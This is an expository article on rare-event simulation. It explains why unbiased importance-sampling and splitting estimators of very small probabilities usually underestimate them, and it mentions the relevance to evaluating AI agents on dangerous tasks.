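# Why Estimates of Very Small Success Probabilities Usually Come Out Too Low

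## Rare-event estimators and what "unbiased" means

Rare-event simulation is a set of statistical and computing methods for estimating probabilities too small to measure by simple repetition. Engineers have used it the longest. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1996), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, cite a standard that a telecommunications network should lose at most one data packet in a billion. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, give other examples, including aircraft collisions, the ruin of insurance companies and particles that get through a nuclear shield. More recently, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applied the same methods to language models, where the rare event may be a harmful output. A related question is how often an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in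 many steps, would complete a dangerous task that it nearly always fails.

Methods of this kind can be right on average and still give too low an estimate almost every time someone uses them. The explanation depends on the difference between an attempt and an evaluation. An *attempt* is one simulated path, or one try by an AI agent, that ends in success or failure. "Success" means only that the event happened, even if the event is a disaster. An *evaluation* is one complete use of an estimation method, which combines many attempts into a single estimate. Most of the trouble comes from how that estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole evaluation, which usually takes too many resources to do often.

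### Plain counting and its cost

The obvious method is to run n attempts, count the successes and divide by n. If the true probability is p, the variance of the result (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p)/n. That figure means little by itself, because an error of 0.001 is trivial when p is 0.5 and enormous when p is 0.00001. So the field measures error in proportion to the true value. The *relative variance* is the variance divided by p², and *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes it as the most common measure of accuracy for one of the two main families of methods below. For plain counting it comes to about 1/(np), as Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, note, and its square root is the relative error:

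relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

Precision depends almost entirely on the expected number of successes, np. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 successes, which means 10 million attempts when p = 0.00001. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million event and gets 100 million attempts. Halving the error requires four times as many attempts.

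Running 10 million attempts may be tolerable when each is a quick queue simulation, but not when each takes an AI agent an hour. A *rare-event estimator* is any method that estimates a very small probability with fewer attempts than plain counting would need. Nearly all such methods belong to one of two families.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the process so that success becomes common, then corrects for the change by giving each attempt a *weight*. The weight is the attempt's probability under the original process divided by its probability under the changed one. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a coin that lands heads once in 80 flips. The coin is replaced with one that lands heads once in 8, and each head counts as a tenth of a head. A thousand flips of the new coin give about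 125 heads, so the estimate is 125/1000 × 1/10, which is 1/80, the correct value. The relative error over a thousand flips falls from about 28% with the original coin to about 8% with the new one.

In general, with n attempts drawn from the changed process,

estimate = (I₁w₁ + I₂w₂ + … + Iₙwₙ) / n

where I is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and w is the weight of that attempt.

An estimator is *unbiased* if its average over all possible evaluations equals the true value. For importance sampling the proof takes two lines. Write P(x) for the probability of a particular attempt x under the original process and Q(x) for its probability under the changed one:

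average of I × w = sum over all x of Q(x) × I(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

= sum over all x of P(x) × I(x) = p

Q cancels out of the sum. Biondini's one condition is that the changed process must be able to produce every successful attempt that the original process could. If Q(x) is zero for some of those attempts, they drop out of the sum, and the average comes out too low no matter how many attempts are run.

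Even a bad Q gives an unbiased estimator if it meets this condition, so unbiasedness alone is a weak reason to choose an estimator. Biondini warns that a bad Q can make the variance much larger than that of plain counting. A perfect Q also exists, under which every attempt returns exactly p, but constructing it requires already knowing p.

In Biondini's worked example, a walker takes 100 steps, each left or right with equal chance, and succeeds if at least 85 are to the right, which has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. In 100,000 plain simulations, no walker came close to 85. He then raised the chance of a step to the right to 0.7. The weight of a walk is now a product of a hundred factors, 1/1.4 for each step right and 1/0.6 for each step left. By direct calculation, about 40 of every 100,000 walks now succeed, and no successful walk has a weight above roughly 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

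By the same cancellation as before, the weights of all the walks, including the failures, average exactly 1. But a typical walk under the changed process has 70 steps to the right and a weight of about 0.0003. The changed process hardly ever produces the walks that keep the average at 1, which look like fair coin-flipping, with about 50 steps each way and weights in the thousands. QuantEcon's *Computing Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* gives the general result that a product of such ratios can have a mean of exactly 1 at every length while converging to zero almost surely.

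In Biondini's walk this does no harm, because only failures get heavy weights and failures add zero to the estimate. In other problems, successes can get heavy weights too. In language models the weight is a product of one ratio per token (a word or piece of a word), and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that such products can give highly skewed estimates, with rare and extreme overestimates.

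### Splitting

Splitting leaves the process unchanged. It copies attempts that are partway to success and continues each copy independently. Hodgson and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 paper on nuclear shielding by Kahn and Harris, who credited von Neumann. The evaluator chooses a series of *levels*, which are intermediate stages on the way to success, and an *importance function*, a score of progress used to select which attempts to copy. People who simulate molecules call that score a reaction coordinate.

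Suppose two levels lie between the start and success, and an attempt has a one-in-ten chance at each of the three stages, so that p is 0.001. Start 1,000 attempts. About 100 reach the first level, and ten copies of each make 1,000 again. About 100 of those reach the second level, and copying them tenfold gives another 1,000, of which about 100 succeed. Then

estimate = successes / (starting attempts × copies made of each)

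where "copies made of each" multiplies up over the levels, here 10 × 10. The result is 100/100,000, or 0.001. In this idealised case a variance formula that Rubino and Tuffin give puts the relative error at about 16%. Plain counting with 3,000 attempts would expect three successes and have a relative error of about 58%.

Splitting is unbiased. Each starting attempt has 10 × 10 = 100 potential lines of descent, and each line, followed alone from start to finish, is an ordinary run of the original process that succeeds with probability p. The expected number of successes from 1,000 starting attempts is therefore 1,000 × 100 × p, and dividing by 1,000 × 100 gives p.

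Lines with a common ancestor are not independent, but this does not bias the estimate, because expected values add even when the terms are dependent. Shared ancestry does increase the estimate's variance. A hundred successes that all descend from one attempt carry far less information than a hundred that arose separately, although the formula counts them the same way.

How well splitting works depends on the number of copies and on the importance function, which scores each state. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that in simple cases the best number of copies is about one divided by the chance of reaching the next level. With more copies the computation explodes, and with fewer the population dies out. The importance function is harder to choose. According to Rubino and Tuffin, the ideal score for a state is the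 probability of success from there, which is the unknown quantity itself. But the proof above doesn't require a good score, so splitting is unbiased even with a badly misleading importance function, as long as every success has to pass through every level.

### Mean, median and most common result

An estimator that returns 1000p once in a thousand evaluations and 0 otherwise is unbiased, because its average is 1000p/1000 = p. Its median, the middle result when all possible results are sorted by size, is 0, and so is its most common result. The estimate is always wrong, and it is too low 999 times in 1,000.

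Plain counting with 100 attempts behaves almost exactly like this estimator when p is 0.00001. About one evaluation in a thousand contains a success, and its estimate is 1/100, which is 1000p. A tutorial from Sandia Labs makes the same point about estimating a one-in-ten-thousand failure probability from a few hundred samples, where the estimate will almost certainly be zero but is still "technically unbiased".

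Repeating the evaluation helps less than one would hope. Ten evaluations all return 0 with a probability of 99%, and even a thousand all return 0 with a probability of 37%. Ten teams comparing their results would probably find that they agree perfectly, but they would learn very little from that agreement.

This estimator's relative variance is 999, which is a warning sign, but nearly all of it comes from the one evaluation in a thousand that nobody is likely to see. The squared relative error of an underestimate can never exceed 1, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out, while that of an overestimate grows with the square of its size. Here the 999 zeros contribute 1 each to the total, and the single overestimate contributes 999², close to a million. Anyone who measures the spread from a handful of evaluations will most likely see only zeros and so find no spread.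 L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues say in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean, and this is an extreme case.

An estimate of zero looks suspicious, but other underestimates may not. If the estimator in the example instead returned 0.5p in 999 of 1,000 evaluations and 500.5p in the remaining one, its average would still be p. Each of the 999 evaluations would give a believable figure that agrees with the others but is half the true value. Rubino and Tuffin simulate a small repairable system whose estimate settles at half the true value in this way, because the sampling misses one of two equally important routes to failure.

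Statisticians have a stricter property that concerns the typical result. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) defines an estimator as *median-unbiased* if it is equally likely to overestimate and underestimate. Neither of the two proofs above establishes this property. Plain counting comes close to it when many successes are expected. With 100 expected, the estimate falls below the true value about 49% of the time and above it about 47%. From here on, "typical estimate" means the median.

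### Three ways to be wrong

A *faulty method* produces estimates with the wrong average. For example, an evaluator who uses splitting might save computing time by discarding any path that falls several levels back, since it will probably never recover. Glasserman and colleagues (1996) show that for a simple queue with 20 levels, discarding paths after a fall of 5 levels makes the average estimate about 20% too low, while waiting for a fall of 10 levels makes it only 0.4% too low. Hodgson and colleagues address a subtler fault. Programs usually simulate a continuous process in small time steps, so they can miss a path that crosses a level and comes back between two steps. The resulting bias is hard to quantify. More attempts make the estimate more precise but remove neither bias.

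*Ordinary scatter* is error in which estimates fall above and below the truth about equally often and get closer to it as the number of attempts grows. The usual "plus or minus" describes it well.

The estimator in the 1000p example is *right-skewed*, meaning that many of its values lie somewhat below the mean and a few lie far above it. More attempts do help here, but the number required can be far larger than you would guess from the visible scatter. The size of the shortfall also depends on the shape of the distribution, and is simple to calculate when the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve.

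Mean squared error, the standard summary of accuracy, can obscure this last kind of error because, as Rubino and Tuffin set out, it equals the variance plus the square of the bias, with no separate term for skew. The data from one evaluation may not reveal the error either. An evaluator whose figure is 20% too low cannot tell from the figure whether the method discarded useful paths or the sampling missed a rare, heavy success. Checking the proof of unbiasedness against what the program does can show whether the method discarded useful paths, but not whether the sampling missed such a success.

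### An estimate is not a bound

An *upper confidence bound* is calculated so that it falls below the true value in at most a stated share of evaluations, often 5%. An unbiased estimate has no such guarantee. The estimate in the 1000p example is unbiased, yet it falls below the true value in 99.9% of evaluations.

The difference matters most for an *inability claim*, a claim that a model's chance of completing a dangerous task is below a stated limit. If the limit is one in a thousand and an agent fails all of 100 attempts, the estimate is 0, which is below any limit. But an agent with a one in a hundred chance of success, ten times the limit, would also fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time. The textbook confidence interval does not help, because its width depends on the successes in the sample, and Rubino and Tuffin note that with no successes it runs from 0 to 0. Other methods give a valid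 upper bound even when every attempt fails. They are simple when attempts are only counted, but if attempts are weighted or copied, they require further assumptions about how much unseen successes could add to the estimate.

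## Calculating how often an estimate falls short

Plain counting, importance sampling and splitting never give negative estimates. If the estimator is unbiased, this limits how often it can greatly overestimate the true probability, but not how often it can greatly underestimate it. An estimate far above the true probability adds a lot to the average, and no negative estimate can offset it.

### Markov's inequality

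Suppose an unbiased estimator returns 10p or more in a share s of evaluations. Those evaluations contribute at least s × 10p to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. Since the average is p,

p ≥ s × 10p, and so s ≤ 1/10.

The same argument with k in place of ten gives *Markov's inequality*: at most one evaluation in k can return k times the true value or more. This holds whatever the method or the shape of the distribution, and it gives a lower bound on p from a single estimate.

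No such rule limits how often an estimate falls short. The estimator in the 1000p example is too low 99.9% of the time, and one that returns a million times p once in a million evaluations, and zero otherwise, is too low 99.9999% of the time. A real example is plain counting with a single attempt, which returns zero with probability 1 − p.

An evaluator who knows the relative variance, v, can calculate a limit on how often large underestimates occur. Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how often a value falls a given distance below its mean, implies that at most a share v/(v + 1/4) of evaluations give half the true value or less. If v is 0.01, that share is about 4%. If v is 25, it is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. However, v is often hard to estimate.

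### Why a product of fractions is skewed

These inequalities only bound how often an estimate falls short. The actual frequency depends on the shape of the estimate's distribution, which in splitting comes from multiplication. In *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, Bréhier (2015) writes p as a product of conditional probabilities, each the chance of reaching one level from the level before. The estimate is the product of the corresponding observed fractions, and it is right-skewed even when each fraction has only ordinary scatter.

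Suppose each fraction comes out either 20% too high or 20% too low, with equal chance. After two stages, the product is 1.44, 0.96, 0.96 or 0.64 times the truth. The average is exactly 1, but three of the four are below 1 because a rise of 20% and a fall of 20% leave a net loss of 4%. After ten stages, the typical estimate is 0.82 of the truth, and 62% of evaluations are too low. After a hundred stages, the typical estimate is 0.13 of the truth, and 86% are too low. The average is still exactly 1 because in rare evaluations well over half of the fractions come out high.

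The logarithm of the estimate is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A sum of many small independent terms roughly follows a bell curve, so the estimate is roughly *log-normal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A log-normal estimate is as likely to be double its median as half of it. Doubling adds more than halving takes away, so the mean is above the median. The estimate is unbiased, so its mean is p and its median is below p.

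Importance-sampling weights are products too, so widely varying weights among the successes can skew that estimator in the same way.

### The log-normal limit for adaptive splitting

For one form of splitting the skew has an exact formula. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* sets its levels during the evaluation instead of in advance. It works as follows:

1. Run R attempts to their end, and record the highest score of progress that each one reached.
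2. Discard the attempt with the lowest maximum. Replace it with a copy of one of the others, cut off where that one first passed the discarded maximum, and continue the copy with fresh random numbers.
3. Multiply the estimate by 1 − 1/R, since R − 1 of the R attempts got past that point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all R attempts have reached the target.

If this takes J replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/R)^J. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that a correctly programmed version is unbiased for any R and any importance function. Their version also handles ties and attempts that reach the last level without succeeding.

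The full distribution is known in an idealised case, where each replacement is an exact and independent draw from the attempts that get past the discarded maximum. This happens, for example, when a path moves continuously along a single line. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) shows that J then has a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for a count of independent random events, with mean and variance both equal to R × ln(1/p).

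The rest is short. Define σ by

σ² = ln(1/p) / R

which is the same as p = exp(−σ²R). J now has mean σ²R² and standard deviation σR, and for large R it is close to a bell curve. The logarithm of 1 − 1/R is about −1/R − 1/(2R²). Multiplying the two gives

ln(estimate) ≈ −σ²R − σ²/2 + σZ = ln p − σ²/2 + σZ

where Z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As R grows with σ held fixed,

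estimate / p → exp(σZ − σ²/2).

Bréhier and colleagues state this limit in a remark on heavy tails, and Bréhier proves it. The median of Z is 0, so the median estimate is exp(−σ²/2) times the true value. An evaluation comes out too low when σZ is less than σ²/2, that is, when Z is less than σ/2. The share of low evaluations is therefore Φ(σ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that Z is below x. The last two columns of the table come from the same formula.

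| σ | Typical estimate ÷ p | Evaluations below p | Evaluations below p/10 | Evaluations above 10p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 60% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 69% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 84% | 44% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 93% | 77% | 1.2% |

Under Markov's inequality, up to 10% of evaluations could exceed 10p, but here the share is always far smaller. At σ = 2, an evaluation is almost 30 times as likely to be at least ten times too low as at least ten times too high.

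The formula also gives the share of the average that comes from evaluations below p, which is Φ(−σ/2). At σ = 2, the 84% of evaluations that fall below p contribute 16% of the average, and the 2.3% that return more than 7.4 times p contribute half. At σ = 3, about one evaluation in 740 returns more than 90 times p, and these contribute half of the average. A set of twenty evaluations at σ = 3 will probably include none of them.

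### A worked case: one in ten billion

When p = 10⁻¹⁰ and R = 100, ln(1/p) is 23.03, σ² is 0.23 and σ is 0.48. The limit formula gives a typical estimate of 0.89 of the true value, with 59% of evaluations too low. The exact values, which can be calculated because J has a known distribution, are 0.90 and 59%. The relative standard deviation (the square root of the relative variance) is 0.51. Achieving this takes about 2,300 replacements, whereas plain counting would need tens of billions of attempts.

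With R = 10, σ² is 2.3 and σ is 1.52. The limit formula gives a typical estimate of 0.32 times the true value, and the exact figure is 0.30. About 78% of evaluations are too low. Roughly a quarter give less than a tenth of the true value, and about 1% give more than ten times it. The relative standard deviation is 3.

The skew depends on p and R only through ln(1/p)/R. If p falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, doubling R keeps σ the same. Bréhier compares two limits. If p stays fixed as R grows, the chance of missing the true value by any given percentage shrinks exponentially. If p shrinks as R grows so that σ stays constant, that chance approaches a positive value. An R that is large enough for one event may therefore be too small for a much rarer one.

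Choosing the levels in advance would still leave the skew. According to Bréhier, fixed levels work best when they are all equally hard to reach, and with many such levels the relative variance approaches ln(1/p)/R, the same σ² as before.

### Why real evaluations do worse

An experiment by Bréhier and colleagues gives an idea of how favourable the idealised case is. They simulated a particle that moves along a line in random steps while a steady drift pushes it back. It starts at 1, and an attempt succeeds if the particle passes 1.9 before it falls below 0.1. In the colder of their two settings, where the random steps are smaller, p is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. They ran six million independent evaluations for each choice of R.

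The paper gives the average of the estimates and the width of a 95% confidence interval for that average, but no relative standard deviation. The width is 2 × 1.96 × (standard deviation)/√N, where N is the number of evaluations, so the standard deviation can be recovered:

standard deviation = width × √N / 3.92

At R = 100, the width is 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ and √N is about 2,449, which gives a standard deviation of 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing this by the average of 1.205 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives a relative standard deviation of about 5, whereas the idealised formula gives 0.51.

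| R | Relative standard deviation in the experiment | Idealised value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 160 | 3.0 |
| 50 | about 15 | 0.76 |
| 100 | about 5 | 0.51 |
| 200 | about 2.6 | 0.35 |

The paper gives these widths to one significant figure. The true value at R = 100 could therefore be anywhere from 2.6 to 7.8, but even 2.6 is five times the idealised value. *Unbiasedness of Some Generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, uses the same formula for the width. It leaves out this experiment and refers readers to the extended version, so it has no second set of figures to compare.

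The size of the time steps probably explains much of the gap. A continuous path passes through every level as it rises, so all copies made at a level start from the same height. A path simulated in steps jumps over levels and lands at varying heights above them. With this drift and temperature, landing 0.1 higher multiplies the chance of success by about e^2.4, or 11, and the random part of a typical step is about 0.09. A few lucky jumps can therefore account for much of the average. In the warmer setting, where p is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ and height matters less, the same calculation gives a relative standard deviation of about 0.5 at R = 100, compared with 0.29 in the idealised case.

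A relative standard deviation does not determine the median. If the estimates in the colder setting were log-normal, which the paper does not test, a relative standard deviation of 5 would correspond to σ = 1.8. The median estimate would then be about a fifth of the truth, and about 82% of evaluations would be too low. For the same p and R, the idealised formula gives a median of about nine tenths of the truth, with about 59% of evaluations too low. The particle here moves in one dimension towards a single target, which is not a hard problem. When Bréhier and colleagues gave the particle two routes to success, some importance functions produced far more scatter.

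The same experiment includes two faulty programs, which show the difference between a wrong average and a correct average of skewed estimates. In discrete time, several attempts often tie for the lowest maximum, and the correct algorithm discards all of them at once. The first faulty program discarded exactly one per round, and its average over six million evaluations was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², almost a hundred times too low. The second made the same mistake and also allowed copying from the tied attempts. Its average was about half the true value. The confidence intervals for both averages excluded the true value. With R = 10, the correct program's estimates varied enormously, but their average over six million evaluations was 1.20 × 10⁻¹⁰, in line with the averages for larger R.

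### The added effect of logarithms

People often report very small probabilities as orders of magnitude, and they tend to average them that way too, which lowers the figure further. If two evaluations return 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, their average is 5.05 × 10⁻⁵, but averaging the exponents gives 10⁻⁵, about a fifth of that. By *Jensen's inequality*, the average of the logarithms is below the logarithm of the average unless every value is the same, because the logarithm curve bends downwards. An estimator that is exactly right on average therefore gives an average order of magnitude that is too low.

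For a log-normal estimator with mean p, the average natural logarithm of the estimates falls below ln p by σ²/2. In powers of ten, this shortfall is 0.22 at σ = 1, 0.87 at σ = 2 and 1.95 at σ = 3. More evaluations do not reduce it. The ordinary average of many evaluations approaches p, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives a value that approaches the median, which at σ = 3 is about a ninetieth of p. Judging the centre of a cloud of points by eye on a logarithmic plot causes the same error.

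Zeros add a further problem, because zero has no logarithm. An evaluator who drops them before averaging biases the average upward. In the 1000p example, only the overestimate would remain.

In the idealised form of adaptive splitting, the count J can be turned into two different estimates of p. Bréhier and colleagues point out that (1 − 1/R)^J is an unbiased estimator of p, while J/R is an unbiased estimator of ln(1/p), which gives exp(−J/R) as a second estimate of p. For p = 10⁻¹⁰ and R = 10, the usual estimate, (1 − 1/R)^J, has the correct average but is too low 78% of the time. The second is too low in about 49% of evaluations, so it is nearly median-unbiased, but its average is about three times the true value. Someone who will add or average many results needs the correct average, while someone who will see only one result may prefer the nearly correct median. This choice is possible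 only because the distribution of J is known in the idealised form, which it generally is not in practice.

### The same problem in physics

Physicists run into both effects when they measure free energy, which sets how much work a change of state requires at a fixed temperature. Jarzynski's equality gives the free-energy difference as −kT × ln(average of exp(−W/kT)), where W is the work done in one repetition of an experiment, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. In *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, Jarzynski separates the *typical* repetitions, which experimenters normally see, from the *dominant* ones, which supply most of the average. His example is a gas in a box that doubles in length when someone pulls a piston out very fast. Typically almost no particle catches up with the piston, so W is about 0 and exp(−W/kT) is about 1. The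 true average is 2ᴺ for N particles, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred. It depends on repetitions in which about half the particles happen to start out towards the piston at around twice its speed. *Fluctuation theorems with optical tweezers* (2025) reports a milder form of this pattern in laboratory data, where most repetitions hardly affect the average but a few rare ones make it jump. Because of the minus sign in the formula, an average that is too low gives a free energy that is too high. *Folding Free Energy Determination of an RNA Three-Way Junction Using Fluctuation Theorems* defines this bias for a finite number of experiments and recommends combining measurements of folding and unfolding. According to Jarzynski's analysis, the reverse process helps because its typical repetitions, played backwards, are the dominant repetitions of the forward one.

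## Finding routes to success that the sampling can miss

The skew described in the previous section arises even when there is only one way, or *route*, to succeed. The shortfall can be larger when there are several. Suppose very few attempts at an intermediate level are on a certain route, but most attempts that finally succeed took it. Most evaluations will then contain no attempts on that route, so they will estimate only the chance of succeeding by other routes.

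### A worked example with two routes

Take a process with one intermediate level and two routes through it.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching level 1 by this route | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of success from there | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success by this route | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Share of attempts at level 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of successes | 17% | 83% |

The two routes together give p = 0.00006. An evaluator using splitting starts 500 attempts and makes 2,000 copies of each one that reaches level 1. The estimate is the number of successes divided by one million (500 × 2,000).

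About 50 of the 500 attempts reach level 1 by route A. The 100,000 copies made from them produce about 10 successes, which adds 0.00001 to the estimate. The expected number of attempts that reach level 1 by route B is only 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, and the chance that none do is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 95.1%. So about 95% of evaluations miss route B and give an estimate of about 0.00001, a sixth of the true value.

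In the other 5%, at least one attempt arrives by route B. Half of its 2,000 copies succeed, and the estimate jumps to about 0.00101, which is 17 times the true value. A few of these evaluations have more than one such arrival, so their average is slightly higher, at 0.001035. The overall average is then

0.9512 × 0.00001 + 0.0488 × 0.001035 = 0.0000095 + 0.0000505 = 0.00006

as it should be for an unbiased estimator.

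An evaluator can't tell from the usual 95% confidence interval that a route was missed. The interval is calculated from the spread among the 500 starting attempts, with the successes of all copies counted toward the starting attempt they came from. In a typical evaluation that missed route B, the interval runs from about 0.000003 to 0.000017, and the true value is more than three times the upper end. In an evaluation that found route B, nearly all the successes descend from a single starting attempt, and the interval runs from below zero to about 0.003. This interval contains the true value, but it looks like the result of a failed evaluation. The 95% interval therefore contains the true value in only about 5% of evaluations, and those are the ones an evaluator would be most tempted to discard.

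Making more copies of each attempt does not help. With 20,000 copies instead of 2,000, the typical interval narrows to between 0.000007 and 0.000013, but it still surrounds the wrong value. The chance of missing route B stays at 95%, because it depends only on the number of starting attempts. Repeating the whole evaluation helps slowly, since ten evaluations would all miss route B about 61% of the time.

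For comparison, the log-normal limit in the previous section gives a typical estimate of 99% of the true value for this p and 500 attempts. Splitting does worse here than plain counting. If a copy takes about as long to run as a full attempt, the same computing time would allow about 100,000 plain attempts. These would yield six successes on average, five of them by route B, and the resulting estimate would have a relative error of about 41%, compared with about 370% for splitting.

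The problem arises because splitting gives every attempt at level 1 the same number of copies, regardless of its chance of success. An attempt on route B has a 0.5 chance of success, about 830 times the average of about 0.0006 for attempts at level 1.

### The theorem behind the example

Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, illustrate the general problem with a sketch of two paths. The most likely path to the intermediate level reaches it at one point, but the most likely path to final success crosses it at another. Splitting then uses computation on copies that start from the wrong place.

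Their Theorem 2 makes this precise for a series of problems in which success becomes ever rarer. Let B be a set of states at some intermediate level. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The chance that an attempt enters the level through B approaches zero.
2. The share of successful attempts that entered through B approaches some value b above zero.
3. The number of starting attempts grows without limit, but slowly enough that the expected number of entries into B, over the whole evaluation, still approaches zero.

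The theorem then implies that, with probability approaching one, an evaluation gives an estimate that looks biased because it behaves like an estimate of (1 − b)p instead of p. If b is 1, so that practically every success goes through B, the estimate can be too low by any factor.

The chance of at least one entry into B is at most the expected number of entries, so it approaches zero by the third condition. Nearly all evaluations therefore contain no entry into B, and every success in them came by another route. Those other routes account for a share 1 − b of the true probability, and leaving out the few evaluations that did enter B hardly changes the average contribution from those routes.

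In the worked example, the expected number of entries is 0.05 and b is 5/6, so (1 − b)p is 0.00001, the figure that 95% of evaluations return. The third condition can hold even when the number of starting attempts is very large. For example, a million attempts will almost certainly miss a route that only one attempt in a billion enters.

Glasserman and colleagues also measured the effect in a simulation of two queues in series, where the rare event is a build-up in both. In one version, this usually happens because the first queue grows well past the required length and then drains into the second. Attempts that will succeed therefore pass the early levels with a much longer first queue than is usual there. The simulation ran for 16 hours and about 12 billion transitions, but its estimate for one of the rarer events was five orders of magnitude below the exact probability, which they calculated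 from a set of linear equations. In another version, the levels matched the most likely path. The estimates were much better, but one 99% confidence interval was still far from the true value. Levels that match the most likely path are necessary for reliable splitting, but they may not be enough.

### The term "apparent bias"

An unbiased estimator shows *apparent bias* when it looks biased because most evaluations miss a rare and important route. Glasserman and colleagues took the term from a paper on importance sampling, *An algorithmic approach to the optimization of importance sampling parameters* (Devetsikiotis and Townsend, 1993; dated 1990 in their reference list). *Statistical Optimization of Dynamic Importance Sampling Parameters for Efficient Simulation* (Devetsikiotis and Townsend, 1993), a report on communication networks by the same two engineers, restates that paper's main result.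 They had proved that, for small samples and a wide range of ways to change the process, changing it too strongly, which they call "over-biasing", makes the estimate fall further and further below the true value, with probability approaching one.

For example, Biondini's walker from the first section succeeds if at least 85 of its 100 steps are to the right, and Biondini raised the chance of each such step to 0.7. If he had raised it to 0.99, practically every walk would have succeeded. But by direct calculation, the typical estimate from 100,000 walks with that change is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, roughly a million times too low.

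This happens because the changed process rarely produces the kind of successful walk that is most common under the original process. Under the original process, nearly all successful walks have 85 steps to the right or very few more. Under the changed process, a typical walk has 99, and its weight is tiny because the original process would almost never produce it. A walk with exactly 85 steps to the right has a weight of about 1.9, but the changed process produces one only about once in nine trillion walks. A high success rate under the changed process is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

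Devetsikiotis and Townsend used their result to improve a search for good settings. Their program tries many ways of changing the process and looks for the one with the smallest estimated variance, but it rejects any setting whose estimate of p falls below a loose lower limit that the user supplies. For one queue with a true probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, they set this limit at 10⁻⁹. Without such a rule, the search could easily choose an over-biased setting, because tiny weights make the measured variance tiny too. Splitting carries the same risk when an evaluator tries several importance functions and keeps the one whose results vary least.

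### An experiment with two channels

Bréhier and colleagues studied a case with two routes to success that are easy to picture. A particle moves at random in a two-dimensional landscape with two deep wells, one near (−1, 0) and the other near (1, 0). Two channels connect them. The upper channel passes through a shallow basin at about (0, 1.5), and the lower crosses a pass at about (0, −0.5). The particle starts at (−0.9, 0), beside the left well. An attempt succeeds if the particle reaches the centre of the right well before it falls back to the centre of the left one.

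The experiment used adaptive multilevel splitting with R = 100 and compared three importance functions:

- the distance from the left well
- the closeness to the right well
- the horizontal coordinate

All three are natural choices. Bréhier and colleagues ran up to six million independent evaluations with each, at three temperatures. p is smallest at the coldest, where the inverse temperature β is 10. To see how much the average depended on a few results, they removed the largest ones and averaged the rest. These are their results at β = 10, in units of 10⁻¹¹.

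| Importance function | Average of all 6 million | Without the largest 100 | Without the largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the left well | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Closeness to the right well | 13 | 1.3 | 0.91 |
| Horizontal coordinate | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

When the score is closeness to the right well, just 100 of the six million results account for about 90% of the average, and 1,000 account for about 93%. When the score is distance from the left well, 1,000 results account for only 23%. The average for closeness to the right well is also about twice the averages for the other two scores, although the true value is the same for all three. Even six million evaluations did not give an accurate estimate, and this time it was too high because the sample happened to include some very large overestimates.

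For two of the importance functions, Bréhier and colleagues then recorded which channel the successful copies in each evaluation had used. These are the results at β = 10.

| | Distance from the left well | Horizontal coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations with a non-zero estimate | 62% | 92% |
| Of these, upper channel only | 51% | 0.04% |
| Of these, lower channel only | 48% | 99% |
| Of these, both channels | 1% | 1% |
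| Average estimate, upper channel only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Average estimate, lower channel only | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With the horizontal coordinate, evaluations that used only the upper channel gave estimates almost 8,000 times as large, on average, as those that used only the lower channel. About 2,200 of the six million evaluations used only the upper channel, and they supplied about three quarters of the overall average. Nearly everyone who ran this method once would have gotten a result from the lower channel alone.

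The size of the shortfall agrees with Theorem 2. The evaluations that used distance from the left well gave an estimated total chance of success of 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, of which 4.6 × 10⁻¹¹ was through the upper channel. So b is about 0.74, and (1 − b)p is 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The evaluations that used the horizontal coordinate and missed the upper channel average about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, including the zeros.

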